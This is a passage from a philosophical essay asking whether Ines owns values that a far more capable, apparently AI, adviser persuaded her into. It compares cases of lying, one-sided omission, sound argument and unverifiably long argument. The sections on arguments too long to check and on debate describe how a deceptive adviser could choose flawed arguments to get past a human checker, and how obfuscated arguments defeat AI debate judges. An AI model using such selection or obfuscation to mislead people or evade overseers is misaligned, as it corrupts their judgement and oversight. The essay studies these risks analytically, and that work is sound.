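Now suppose that the adviser says exactly the same words but works for the trust that will receive her savings. It has no opinion about special duties and chose its facts because similar facts had persuaded similar people. This adviser is at fault under Gorin's and Klenk's accounts. It is less clearly at fault under Noggle's, because an adviser with no view about what is relevant isn't trying to lead Ines away from it. It falls outside Breakey's definition because it doesn't believe its own thesis, though Breakey says that such cases may be just as wrong.

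Breakey's verdict on the sincere adviser is more convincing than Noggle's. If sincerity is enough, an adviser is allowed to leave out more as it becomes surer of its conclusion, and one that reasons far better than Ines will often have grounds to be sure. She would then have the least protection where she most needs it. Nor can the adviser claim it lacked time, because a month is long enough to mention one objection. Its one good defence is that Ines may already have known that people feel special duties towards the living, since she once favoured them herself. If the adviser had reason to think she knew, it could fairly leave her to bring those duties up.

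Conflicts like these lead some philosophers to give up on defining manipulation. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of his book, Shlomo Cohen reviews the main attempts and suspects that none can succeed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he instead identifies manipulation by its resemblance to clear cases, and features such as concealment and the exploitation of weaknesses count towards it. On this view, version A would be close to the clear cases, version C far from them, and version B somewhere between.

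### Whether the value is hers

Whether the adviser manipulated Ines and whether her new value is her own are separate questions. Suppose a second adviser makes the same false claim as the one in version A, but believes it because it relied on a bad survey of philosophers. It isn't lying, and it cares about giving Ines good reasons, so neither Noggle nor Klenk would call its behavior manipulative. Yet she hears the same words, trusts them for the same reasons and ends up with the same value. It's hard to see how the value could be hers after the honest mistake but not after the lie.

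Someone could reply that it matters in itself whether another agent has imposed their will on Ines. De Marco and Cyr, in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, survey views of this kind about responsibility. The usual objection to these views is that a natural force, such as a stroke, could have the same effect as a manipulator. The views may be right that Ines has a complaint against the liar that she doesn't have against the honest adviser, but that complaint concerns how the liar treated her.

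The answers can also differ in the other direction. Suppose the adviser in version C used a sound argument only because such arguments work on people like Ines. On Klenk's account, it acted manipulatively. But she followed every step, and the steps support the conclusion whatever the adviser's motives were. She could forget who gave her the argument and still have all of her reasons. Klenk also separates the two questions, noting that the account defines manipulative action but not what it is to be manipulated.

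Breakey argues that manipulating someone's beliefs makes the choices that follow less self-determined, and quotes George Tsai's remark that sometimes what matters is "having one's choice count as 'one's own'". This is plausible about Bob, but the missing facts seem to explain it better than Anna's intentions do. If Bob had taken his views from a library book with those pages torn out, he would have had the same gap in his knowledge when he chose. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, denies that all manipulation disrespects autonomy, so a verdict about the adviser can't settle the question about Ines.

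Whether the value is Ines's own depends more on how much she had to base her judgement on. In version C she had everything she needed, so the value is hers even if the adviser's motives were bad. In version A she may have had very little. If she changed her mind mainly because she believed that all the experts had changed theirs, she never assessed the claims of future people, and it is doubtful that the value is hers until she finds other support for it.

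Version B lies between these two. The suffering that the adviser described is a real reason to care about future people, and Ines responded to it as a reason, so she has a better claim to her value than in version A. But she made up her mind after a month of hearing only one side, and the side she didn't hear was the one most likely to make her hesitate. Her claim is weaker if the adviser was her only source than if she already knew about special duties and had thought them over. It seems more accurate to call the value partly hers than to insist on a yes or no.

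### An honest adviser who settles the outcome

An adviser can avoid all these faults and still determine what Ines ends up valuing. Suppose it believes everything it says, tells her at the start that it hopes to change her mind, and presents the case for special duties as strongly as it can before explaining why it disagrees. It would drop its argument at once if it found a flaw. None of the accounts gives grounds for calling this manipulation. But the adviser could also be so persuasive that Ines would have finished the month believing the opposite if the adviser had honestly believed it.

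The children cannot say that anyone deceived their mother or hid anything from her, but they can say that her value depends entirely on what the adviser happened to think. The adviser might reply that its opinion depends on the evidence, so her value does too. That would be a good reply if the adviser never made mistakes, but its honesty ensures only that Ines hears its real opinion.

Her ability to notice the adviser's honest mistakes protects her from them. In version C the argument is short, so if the adviser had sincerely defended the opposite conclusion with a bad step, she would have had a fair chance of finding it. Her agreement then depends on the quality of the argument as well as on the adviser. If the adviser's honest mistakes would have convinced her as easily as its sound arguments did, her careful reflection made no difference to the result, even though nobody interfered with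 it.

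## Arguments too long or too hard to check

In version D, Ines accepts a conclusion after sampling a few dozen of the forty thousand steps behind it. The argument is sound and the adviser is honest, but she would probably have accepted a bad argument of the same length.

To check an argument, she has to confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones. She also has to judge the premises, since valid steps from a false premise don't establish the conclusion. Often the hardest part is noticing what the adviser left out. She could read every line of an argument for equal concern and never think of special duties, because the argument doesn't mention them.

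If someone wrote the argument in a formal language, a proof checker (a program that verifies each inference) could go through all forty thousand steps. Ines would still have to judge the premises and decide whether the formal symbol for "counts equally" means what she means by the phrase. Mathematicians have the same problem. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) points out that someone has to read a formal statement well enough to rule out a mistranslation.

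### Two calculations

Suppose the argument has only 200 steps, and Ines judges each one correctly 99 percent of the time. Her chance of judging them all correctly is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives the same formula for a language model checking a correct proof. Even a reader who made an average of one mistake in ten thousand steps would have less than a 2 percent chance of getting through forty thousand without one.

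The calculation rests on the assumptions that every step is equally hard and that a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at another more likely. Real mistakes tend to cluster. A reader who misunderstands one term, for instance, may go wrong wherever it appears and nowhere else. If Ines's mistakes cluster this way, her chance of a perfect reading is higher than 13 percent.

The figure is also less alarming than it looks, because it is not the chance of accepting a bad argument. If exactly one of the 200 steps is flawed, she has a 99 percent chance of catching it. But she will also object to about two of the sound steps, and then has to work out which objection is right. Rereading the argument or asking a friend to check it would help.

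Suppose that Ines catches any given flawed argument 95 percent of the time, and the adviser can choose among 50 flawed arguments for the same conclusion. The chance that she would catch all of them is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 percent, so there is about a 92 percent chance that she would miss at least one.

This calculation also assumes that her chance of catching one argument doesn't depend on whether she would catch another. If all 50 contained the same flaw in different words, she might catch all of them or none, and the chance that one escapes her would be only 5 percent. The adviser also has to know which argument will work. If it picked at random, it would succeed one time in twenty, and if it tried one after another, she would become suspicious after the first few failures. But an adviser that could predict her reactions would need to show her only one argument.

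A 95 percent catch rate is a generous assumption. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in them. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors overall and 55 percent of the largest ones. Spotting a bad rating is a different task from spotting a bad argument, but if Ines caught only 44 percent of flawed arguments, three would give the adviser a 91 percent chance of getting at least one past her.

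### When agreement stops tracking merit

The adviser's selection of arguments threatens Ines's ownership of her values more than the arguments' length does. She can make fewer mistakes by taking more care, but the adviser can offset this by searching longer. If she raised her catch rate from 95 to 99 percent, the adviser could restore its 92 percent chance of finding a flawed argument she would miss by choosing among 250 arguments instead of 50.

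Suppose a listener is convinced by nine in ten sound arguments, and by one in twenty flawed arguments when they reach her at random. Her agreement would then be good evidence that an argument was sound. The low error rates in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* likewise apply only if nobody chose the flawed proofs to deceive the checker. But an adviser that chooses arguments with her weaknesses in mind can win her agreement to a false conclusion about as often as to a true one. Her agreement then no longer depends on the merit of the argument, even though she is still reasoning.

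It isn't obvious whether this counts as bypassing. For example, a shopkeeper might run every banknote through a detector. A forger buys the same model, prints fifty kinds of note, and spends only the kinds that pass. The shopkeeper's detector examines every note and never malfunctions, so the forger hasn't bypassed it in the usual sense, but its approval of these notes is no evidence that they are genuine.

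Similarly, the adviser changes Ines's mind through her capacity to assess reasons rather than bypassing it. It seems simpler to keep Mele's notion of bypassing narrow and accept that a value can fail to be one's own even when nobody bypassed anything. Mele could widen the notion to include any influence that makes the result independent of how good the reasons are, but bypassing would then become a matter of degree, because every persuader selects to some extent, if only by dropping the points an audience would see through. Assessing reasons helps to make a value one's own because it lets the quality of the reasons affect what one accepts. If the adviser has removed that effect, going through the process does little to make the value Ines's own.

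In version D, the adviser didn't search for an argument that would get past her. But the argument is so long that she could hardly have told it from a flawed one by checking it. Suppose she checked forty of its forty thousand steps, picked at random. If exactly one step was bad, she had a one in a thousand chance of picking it. An argument with about 2,900 bad steps would still pass her check one time in twenty. Finding no flaws in forty steps therefore shows her that flaws are not very common, which is little help if a single flaw would make the argument fail.

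### Flaws that nobody can find

Ines could bring in a second adviser to look for mistakes. AI safety researchers study a similar arrangement called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The judge doesn't have to check a whole argument if the opposing system can point to the step that fails.

Some evidence suggests that people judge claims more accurately when an opponent argues the other side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological topics, before and after they saw one or two AI systems argue. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate between two systems, but it did not improve among those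 who dealt with a single system arguing for one answer. Although the debates were short and concerned questions with known answers, the people who read them still chose wrongly more than 40 percent of the time.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a more basic difficulty, which they found in debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being the wrong one.

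For example, when a huge number is the product of two primes, a quick test can show that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can deny this by dividing the smaller numbers into ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and that may take more computing power than anyone has.

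A judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because an honest argument may also be long and fail if any one step is wrong. The dishonest debater can then claim that it probably contains a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater vouching for a complicated argument and another doubting it, and nearly every step that anyone checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano had more success with omissions. If a debater's claims were all true but misleading as a whole, as in version B, their rules let the opponent challenge whether the claims supported the answer.

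An honest adviser may have no shorter argument to offer. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, reasoning that is short for an AI system can become infeasibly long when put in a form a human can judge. The forty thousand steps might faithfully translate something the adviser grasps in a few. They might also contain a mistake the adviser can't find, and a rival who was sure the conclusion was false might be unable to show Ines where the argument fails.

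*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which a debater would gain little from an obfuscated argument. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks an estimate, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn, until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge. The prover earns points by correctly identifying the estimator's errors. If one claim in a hundred is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 1 percent chance of being false, and the prover will find almost no error to exploit.

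An honest prover can rely on these rules only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts would not change the conclusion much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of the claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies support it, serious flaws in a few of them will not change the majority. An argument that fails if any step fails is much less stable. The rules reject some correct but unstable arguments, because the rules provide no way to tell them from false ones.

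Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) gave a shorter account of the proposal in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In a reply, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In the first test of the rules in training, reported in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) did not get truthful reasoning from the very small models they used. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still lists obfuscated arguments among its unresolved concerns.

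Stability matters to Ines even without a formal debate, because it determines whether she can check the case by sampling it. Suppose the adviser could rebuild its case so that the conclusion would stand even if up to a tenth of the parts were bad. If more than a tenth were bad, a random sample of forty parts would include at least one bad part more than 98 percent of the time. A sample with no bad parts would therefore be good evidence for the conclusion, provided that Ines chose the parts herself and could recognise a bad one. Her agreement would then depend on the quality of the case, much as it does in version C.

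### Refusing to be moved

If the adviser can't rebuild its case, Ines could decline to change her mind. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this policy in the 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young reader of fringe history, Alexander found Immanuel Velikovsky's theories obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals. The cycle ended only when Alexander read other fringe writers, who were almost as convincing and contradicted one another. They couldn't all be right, so in this field finding a theory convincing was no guide to whether it was true. Alexander decided to accept what professors of archaeology say and to ignore even excellent arguments against it.

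If a false argument would sound just as convincing as a true one, then sounding convincing is not evidence, and a person should keep the view she started with. This principle applies to the adviser with fifty flawed arguments. If Ines knew the adviser could find a convincing argument for either conclusion, being convinced would give her no reason to change her mind.

Alexander admits that the policy has a drawback. People who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. The drawback is at least as serious for values. Daniel, who learned to love open inquiry in a snowbound library, would have kept the outlook his community gave him if he had refused to be moved by books he wasn't trained to assess.

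Refusing also doesn't make Ines's old value more her own. She may have picked up her preference for the living without examining any argument for it, and if no argument could now change it, it doesn't depend on her assessment of reasons either. Refusing keeps her independent of this particular adviser, which is valuable when the adviser may be manipulating her, but she could still be living by values she has never examined.

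She could be more selective and ask the adviser to argue for the opposite conclusion as well as it can. If she found both cases equally convincing, she would have learned what Alexander learned from the fringe historians, and she could set both aside. If she found a serious flaw in one, she would have some reason to trust her judgement on this subject, though a deceptive adviser could have planted that flaw for her to find.

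### Conclusions on someone's word

In version D, Ines considers the argument but doesn't check it properly. She accepts the conclusion largely because the adviser vouches for it, which philosophers call *deference*. Galley (2026) argues in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that persuasion aims to help the listener appreciate how the reasons support the conclusion. A speaker invites *blunt deference* by offering a reason without expecting the listener to see why it is one. The adviser gives Ines thousands of reasons, as a persuader would, but it can't expect her to appreciate how they fit together, so by Galley's standard she is deferring.

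Accepting a conclusion in this way is different from understanding it. Alison Hills invented the case of Eleanor that Brick used in her two experiments. Hills argued in 2009 that Eleanor could learn from her friend that eating meat is wrong and still not understand why. For Hills, someone who understands why something is wrong can explain the reasons in her own words, draw the conclusion from them herself, and work out what follows in a similar case where the reasons are slightly different.

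Ines lacks these abilities in version D, and this matters when she signs over half her savings. In version C, she knows the argument was about how much people count, so she can see that it leaves open what a mother owes her own children. In version D, some of the steps she never read might be about what parents owe their children. She can't tell whether her new value overrides her children's claims, and she would have to ask the adviser how far her own value extends.

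Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything wrong with taking moral views on trust. *Pessimists* about moral testimony think there is. Sarah McGrath, a pessimist, noted in 2009 that this view is puzzling if there are moral facts, because people happily defer to experts about other kinds of fact. Paulina Sliwa, an *optimist*, argued in 2012 that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. People often ask a friend what they ought to do because they suspect that self-interest is distorting their own judgement, and this seems sensible.

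Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore a position between these two, on which someone else's word is never a good enough reason to form a moral judgement but can be a reason to revise one. Ines could become less sure of her old view because a good judge rejects it, and wait to adopt the new one until she found reasons she could follow.

Much of this debate is about whether a person who defers has knowledge or acts well. Mogensen (2015), in *Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity*, comes closer to the question of whether a person's values are their own. According to Brick, Mogensen holds that moral deference seems wrong because it conflicts with the ideal of being true to oneself. Brick's second experiment suggests that many people think this way. Participants tended to agree that Eleanor was being true to herself when she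 took a friend's word about cooking meat, but not when she took it about whether eating meat is wrong.

But Mogensen doubts that the ideal can survive careful scrutiny, so he thinks his explanation supports the optimists. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, defends a moderate pessimism but rejects the main existing explanations of it, including the one based on autonomy.

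### Whether trust in experts extends to values

Ines could reply that she takes most of her beliefs on trust. She has never tested her medicines or measured the distance to the sun, but nobody would say that her beliefs about these things belong to the pharmacist or the astronomer. If a belief were her own only when she had checked it herself, hardly any of her beliefs would be.

This is right about facts, partly because she uses them for her own purposes. When she takes her doctor's word that a drug is safe, she still decides what to do with that information, perhaps because she wants to stay healthy for her children. A new basic value, however, changes the purposes that guide such decisions.

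The reply does extend to values that depend on values she already holds. Suppose Ines hates cruelty, and a zoologist tells her that lobsters feel pain. She comes to care about how cooks treat lobsters. This concern is her own, even though she has never read a study of lobster nerves, because the zoologist only showed her that her hatred of cruelty applies to lobsters too.

Version D may be similar. If the argument starts from Ines's own convictions and every step is valid, the adviser has only drawn out what follows from what she already believed. This is a good reason to think the value is hers, but she still needs her own judgement to decide whether to accept the conclusion or give up a premise, since a valid argument shows only that she can't consistently accept all the premises and reject the conclusion. In version C, she sees that keeping her old view would mean believing that a date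 reduces how much a person counts, which she can't believe. In version D, she doesn't know which of her convictions the argument depends on, so she can't tell what she would have to give up to reject it.

Ines's decision to trust the adviser can still be her own. Dworkin's monk remains autonomous under his vow of obedience if he took it after free reflection. She might have equally good grounds for her trust, such as the adviser's record on questions she could check and its frankness about what she hadn't checked. But if she discovered that the adviser was unreliable, she would lose most of her reason for holding the value, whereas in version C she would still have the argument.

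In version D, the trust is Ines's own, and the value is hers only through that trust. Her claim to the value is weaker than in version C, but stronger than in version A, where the adviser abused her trust, or version E, where she had no say. Her claim would be stronger if the argument were stable enough for her sample to be informative. It would be much weaker if the adviser could have won her agreement to the opposite conclusion just as easily, even if she had sampled just as carefully.

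Her claim can also improve with time. According to *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), it is probably easier to reach understanding from knowledge than from ignorance, so accepting a moral claim on trust need not stop anyone from learning the reasons for it. Ines could look for a shorter argument for the conclusion. If she found the one in version C, the value would be her own even if she later stopped trusting the forty thousand steps. But Covaci (2019) argues that repeated moral deference is bad to the extent that it replaces deliberation, because people who keep deferring neither use nor develop their ability to deliberate. If Ines takes every new question back to the adviser, she may become less able to do the thinking that would make her first borrowed value her own.

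## Whether grasping good reasons is enough

Ines's friends might say that if she can now see for herself why future people count as much as the living, the value is hers, whoever got her to see it. Someone who needs a friend to point out a faint star still sees it herself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a related thought in Aristotle, who identified the rational part of the soul as most truly a person's own. In the modern form of this idea, a value is someone's own if she holds it through a working capacity to recognise good reasons. This view is the most favourable to the weaker side in lopsided persuasion, because the adviser's superiority does not count against her.

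### The dictator's son

The best-known argument for a view of this kind comes from Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*. Wolf imagines JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up at his father's side and takes him as a model. As an adult, JoJo has people imprisoned or tortured on a whim, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers emphatically that he does. He has every inner attitude that Frankfurt's account requires, yet Wolf doubts that he is responsible for what he does.

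Wolf's explanation is that JoJo cannot tell right from wrong and, after such a childhood, cannot correct his values. Excusing him because he did not create his own character would excuse everyone, since nobody does. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, set out the resulting account. A responsible person's desires govern her actions, her deepest self governs those desires, and that self is *sane*, meaning able to recognise right and wrong.

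Wolf's *Freedom within Reason* (1990) describes the same ability as the power to do the right thing for the right reasons, and does not also require the power to ignore those reasons. Russell's *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"* (2024) recounts Wolf's example of a swimmer who sees good reason to save a drowning child. It is hard to see how being able to let the child drown would make her freer in any way worth wanting. Wolf's *Asymmetrical freedom* (1980) had already concluded that someone who does right for the right reasons can be free even if she could not have done anything else, while someone who does wrong is free only if she could have done better.

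If this is correct, it helps Ines. The argument in version C may leave her unable to believe that dates matter, and the adviser may have known that it would. Neither fact counts against her as long as she sees the reason. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, argue that a wider range of examples shows the asymmetry to be false. In later work, they say that an addict is excused by damage to his rational powers, not by his lack of alternatives. Ines's friends could accept that, since rational powers are what they care about.

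Faraci and Shoemaker doubted that most people share Wolf's reaction to JoJo. They gave students different versions of his story and asked how blameworthy he was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Students who read only that he was a cruel dictator gave an average of 5.8. Those who also read about his upbringing, in a country cut off from the outside world, gave 4.77, so they still blamed him substantially. Some students may not have believed that anyone could fail to see that torture is wrong, which is how Faraci and Shoemaker's own classes had usually reacted. If so, they were rejecting Wolf's description of JoJo, and the result doesn't show what they would think of a man who really couldn't see it.

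### Sour grapes and the deferential wife

JoJo is an extreme case, and many philosophers have come to substantive accounts by way of more ordinary ones. Jon Elster took the title of *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A preference is *adaptive*, in Elster's sense, when someone stops wanting a thing because she can't have it, without realising that this is why. A girl whose village has no secondary school may conclude that books bore her. She stands by this opinion, nobody tricked her into it, and she can tell the story of her childhood without distress. But her boredom comes from the lack of a school and has nothing to do with books. (Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.)

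If a school opened, the girl's interest might return. Internalised oppression is harder to detect because the interest may never have existed. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, discusses Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and tends not to form interests or ideals of her own. She is proud of this life, and no law or threat keeps her in it. On Gerald Dworkin's theory, she can be autonomous if she freely chose to defer, but Paul Benson and Andrea Westlund think something is wrong with her autonomy.

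Tests like Christman's have trouble with the deferential wife because she has no earlier self to compare with the present one. In *Limiting Heteronomy*, Rodríguez Apólito (2020) argues that procedural theories can handle an isolated episode of manipulation but not sexism or racism that shapes a person's whole development. In *Free Will*, Watson (1982) made a similar point about the contented citizens of *Brave New World*, who may well act on the desires they want to act on.

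Saying that nobody can autonomously want to be servile would condemn the wife's choice without finding out anything about her. Rodríguez Apólito adds that the leading substantive accounts leave too little room for people who resist oppression while living under it. An account based on capacity draws finer distinctions, because it depends on whether the wife *can* see that her own interests give her reasons. If she would be dismayed to watch her daughter live the same way, she can probably recognise such reasons and is setting them aside in her own case. If she can't see anything to regret even in her daughter living that way, it is more likely that her upbringing damaged the capacity.

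### The reason-first account

Wolf's argument is about responsibility, and applying it to self-government takes a further step. JoJo's cruelty is his own in one sense, since it expresses what Wolf calls his real self. Knutzen (2020) supplies that step in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, with three arguments against purely procedural views. Knutzen's alternative, the *reason-first* account, identifies autonomy with the capacity to recognise and act on genuine reasons and values.

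One argument is that autonomous people are responsible for their choices in the strong sense that others may admire or criticise how they choose, and should usually let them live with the results. Treating someone this way is hard to justify if she cannot detect what makes a choice good or bad, however warmly she endorses what she does. Knutzen compares her to a blindfolded darts player. Similarly, if a precocious seven-year-old wanted to do something dangerous, a stranger would have more reason to let her go ahead if she seemed sensitive to the considerations for and against it than if she merely had a settled outlook of her own.

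Another argument concerns ignorance. Most philosophers agree that a smoker who has never heard of the health risks is less autonomous in smoking than one who has. Knutzen imagines a smoker who knows the risks but does not know what is good for her, or that her own good gives her any reason to choose one way or the other. She seems just as ignorant, so a theory that counts ignorance of facts against autonomy should also count ignorance of values.

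Finally, Knutzen argues that a theory should explain why autonomy is worth promoting. Parents want their children to have good options and to be able to appreciate them. It is less obvious why anyone should work hard to promote reflective acceptance of whatever a person happens to want.

The argument from ignorance is the most relevant to Ines, but a proceduralist can answer it. The first smoker's ignorance defeats her own aims, like that of John Stuart Mill's man on an unsafe bridge, who doesn't want to fall into the river. The second smoker's ignorance doesn't, because she doesn't care about her health. Someone who thinks that self-government starts from a person's own aims can therefore treat the two cases differently. Knutzen could reply that a person who can't assess any of her aims is at the mercy of whichever ones she picked up. O'Shea similarly complains in *Autonomy and Orthonomy*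 that self-government turns into caprice without some responsiveness to reasons. The reply is convincing about someone who is blind to all value, but less so about someone who is wrong on a single question.

Knutzen also says that authenticity is not what entitles a choice to protection from interference. "Authentic" here means roughly that a choice reflects who the person is, so JoJo's choices would be authentic. But if a value is authentic when a person governs herself by acting on it, Knutzen's account competes directly with Frankfurt's and Christman's.

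### What Ines can see

By this standard, the value she reaches in version C is her own, and it doesn't matter that her adviser could see the reason sooner and see further than she could. In version B she grasps only some of the relevant reasons, so her claim to the value as her own is weaker.

In version A she has only a false report about philosophers. She would be no more autonomous if the report were an honest mistake rather than a deception, because Knutzen thinks the source of misinformation doesn't matter to autonomy in itself, though deception may do further harm if it puts one person in another's power.

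Version D depends on how much she understands beyond her reason to trust the adviser. The adviser might help by reducing the forty thousand steps to ten headings and explaining how each supports the next. She would then understand the plan of the argument, as a student can follow the strategy of a proof without checking every lemma. This is an improvement because she could explain what her value is based on. But an unsound argument can have an equally sensible plan, so she would still have to trust the adviser that the details are correct.

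Version E has the strangest result. Suppose that on the morning after the operation Ines asks herself why dates should matter, works out the argument in version C on her own, and sees that it is sound. She now holds the value because she grasps the reasons for it, so if grasping good reasons is enough, the value is her own within hours of the operation. De Marco would require her to test it for much longer. Her friends could compare the surgeon to one who removes a cataract and lets the patient see for herself. That comparison holds only if she would have noticed a bad argument, and people who are already convinced of something tend to be lenient with arguments for it.

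### Teachers and pupils

Education is lopsided persuasion on a large scale. A nine-year-old cannot match her teacher's arguments, check most of what she hears, or predict where a lesson is going. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists make autonomy the central goal of a liberal education. That goal would make little sense if being outmatched by a persuader were enough to make a value not one's own.

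Philosophers of education have tried to separate teaching from indoctrination by what the teacher teaches, how, and with what aim, but none of these is a reliable test. A school can indoctrinate pupils with humane and correct opinions by drilling them until they can't question what they were taught. Teaching a two-year-old not to bite isn't indoctrination, though nobody does it by argument. The elders who told Daniel that outsiders' books were sinful may have sincerely wanted what was best for him. A better guide is whether the pupil becomes more able to assess what she learned, including the parts her teacher cares about most, or less able, which indicates indoctrination.

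The pupil's later independence is good evidence of this capacity, but it can mislead. A man who left a sect's school forty years ago may defend all its doctrines without help and never take an objection seriously. He no longer depends on his teachers, but they may have left him unable to respond to reasons against what they taught. A girl who dies at twelve never becomes independent, but that doesn't make her schooling indoctrination.

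O'Shea borrows Richard Arneson's example of a parent who tries to help his son walk on his own, but does it in a way that guarantees the boy won't. An adviser can make the same mistake by supplying every answer. To find out whether Ines can manage alone, her cousin could raise a new objection while the adviser is away, such as that people not yet born don't count because nobody knows who they will be. If she understood version C, she will notice that this objection has nothing to do with dates and needs a separate answer, but if she can only repeat that dates don't matter, she has learned a formula without understanding the reasons behind it.

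A child's dependence also differs from Ines's in version D. Children take values on trust for years, but most of them grow into adults who can examine those values. Ines is already an adult, and the forty thousand steps will still be beyond her at seventy. Unless someone finds a shorter argument, her dependence will be permanent.

### Whether she has to be right

If Ines's new value is correct, her old one was mistaken. If people own only the values that good reasons support, the old value then wasn't hers, although she had held it for years and nobody had interfered with her. Whether the surgery in version E left her with a value of her own would also depend on which value the surgeon implanted. He could make concern for future people her own by enabling her to see the reasons for it, but if there are no good reasons to discount future people, he could never make discounting them her own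 in the same way.

Wolf and Knutzen both reply that a person needs the *capacity* to recognise good reasons and may fail to use it. Wolf's example is Rose, a professor who watches television when she ought to be marking papers. Unlike JoJo, Rose could have seen what she should do and done it, so the failure is hers. Knutzen similarly says that Adam and Eve can autonomously eat the forbidden fruit if they can appreciate the reasons against it. Ines could have seen through her old view at any time, so it was her own.

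This is a good reply, but it creates a problem for Ines's friends. The lie in version A didn't make her worse at reasoning, so if an intact capacity is enough, the value she acquired in that version is hers too. If she must also have used the capacity successfully, that value isn't hers, but neither is any value she reached through an honest mistake. Knutzen recognises a similar ambiguity in accounts of this kind and is inclined to keep both ideas, treating the capacity as what makes people responsible and its successful use as a further ideal.

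An option between the two works better for ownership. In a passage that Russell quotes, Wolf says that being able to do something requires having the necessary skills and knowledge and not being prevented from using them. The lie in version A kept Ines from using hers, as does the sheer length of the argument in version D. But if a short, open argument with one bad step had misled her, she would have had a fair chance of catching the mistake, and the mistaken value would be her own. On this reading, she must have been in a position to recognise good reasons and see through bad ones, but she need not have grasped good ones.

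O'Shea discusses a related objection from Christman, who thinks that requiring people to respond to objective reasons takes the self out of self-government and reduces autonomy to clear thinking. O'Shea answers that recognising reasons is one of the central things people do, so someone who acts on a reason she recognises is not submitting to an outside power. But O'Shea also accepts Friedrich Schiller's warning that reason can tyrannise the rest of a person. Ines might follow every step in version C, find no fault, and still feel nothing for people five centuries away. If she then gave away half her savings against all her affections, she would be obeying an argument. She would also have changed her opinion without yet gaining a value in Mele's sense.

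### Who decides what a good reason is

Ines and her children disagree about whether the living have a special claim on her. The adviser helped her see something if she is right, but kept her from seeing something if her children are right. They therefore have to settle that disagreement before they can settle whether she grasped good reasons.

Anyone with enough authority can describe disagreement as an inability to see reason, and this has happened in practice. Wolf suggests that the slaveowners of the 1850s were less than fully responsible because their society had given them mistaken values that they could not help having. Defenders of slavery made the same kind of claim about the people they enslaved. In 1851, for example, the American physician Samuel Cartwright classified enslaved people's urge to escape as a disease.

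Wolf's account requires less agreement than this suggests. According to Fischer and Ravizza, it conflicts only with the quite extreme view that no system of values is better than any other. Wolf also holds that reason often leaves more than one acceptable choice, a position she calls Normative Pluralism. A responsible person then has to appreciate the case for each choice, though not every possible consideration. Someone who thinks Ines reached the wrong conclusion could still agree that she appreciates the case on both sides.

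Knutzen argues that everyone above a threshold of competence has the right to make their own decisions, that this threshold need not be high, and that the right need not increase with ability. Ines's children would need far more than a disagreement about future people to show that she falls below the threshold.

It is harder to establish whether the capacity was working on this particular question. Wolf concedes that we often can't be sure how hard it was for someone to do better, and so whether she was responsible. The children can at least look for evidence that does not depend on who is right. They would learn little from hearing Ines defend her new view fluently, since people in the Swedish park fluently defended opinions they had just rejected. They could ask her to make the best case for special duties to the living, and to say what would change her mind. If she can no longer explain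 why anyone found her old view convincing, they have some reason to doubt that she weighed it, even if her new one is correct.

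## Imbalance of power, consent and the ability to stop

If grasping good reasons is enough to make a value one's own, the adviser's superiority does not count against Ines's value. An opposing view treats the superiority itself as the fault. A slave whose kindly master never gives him an order is still a slave, because the master could start giving orders at any time. Ines spent a month with an adviser that could have talked her into almost anything. On the opposing view, that might also mean her value is not her own, even in version C, where the argument was sound and she followed every step.

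### Freedom from other people's wills

This thought fits the account of autonomy that Garnett (2014) defends in *The Autonomous Life*, on which a person is autonomous to the extent that others would find it hard to subject her to their wills. Garnett thinks self-rule is the absence of rule by others, so he needs no theory of the self, unlike the many philosophers who look for an inner self that ought to be in charge.

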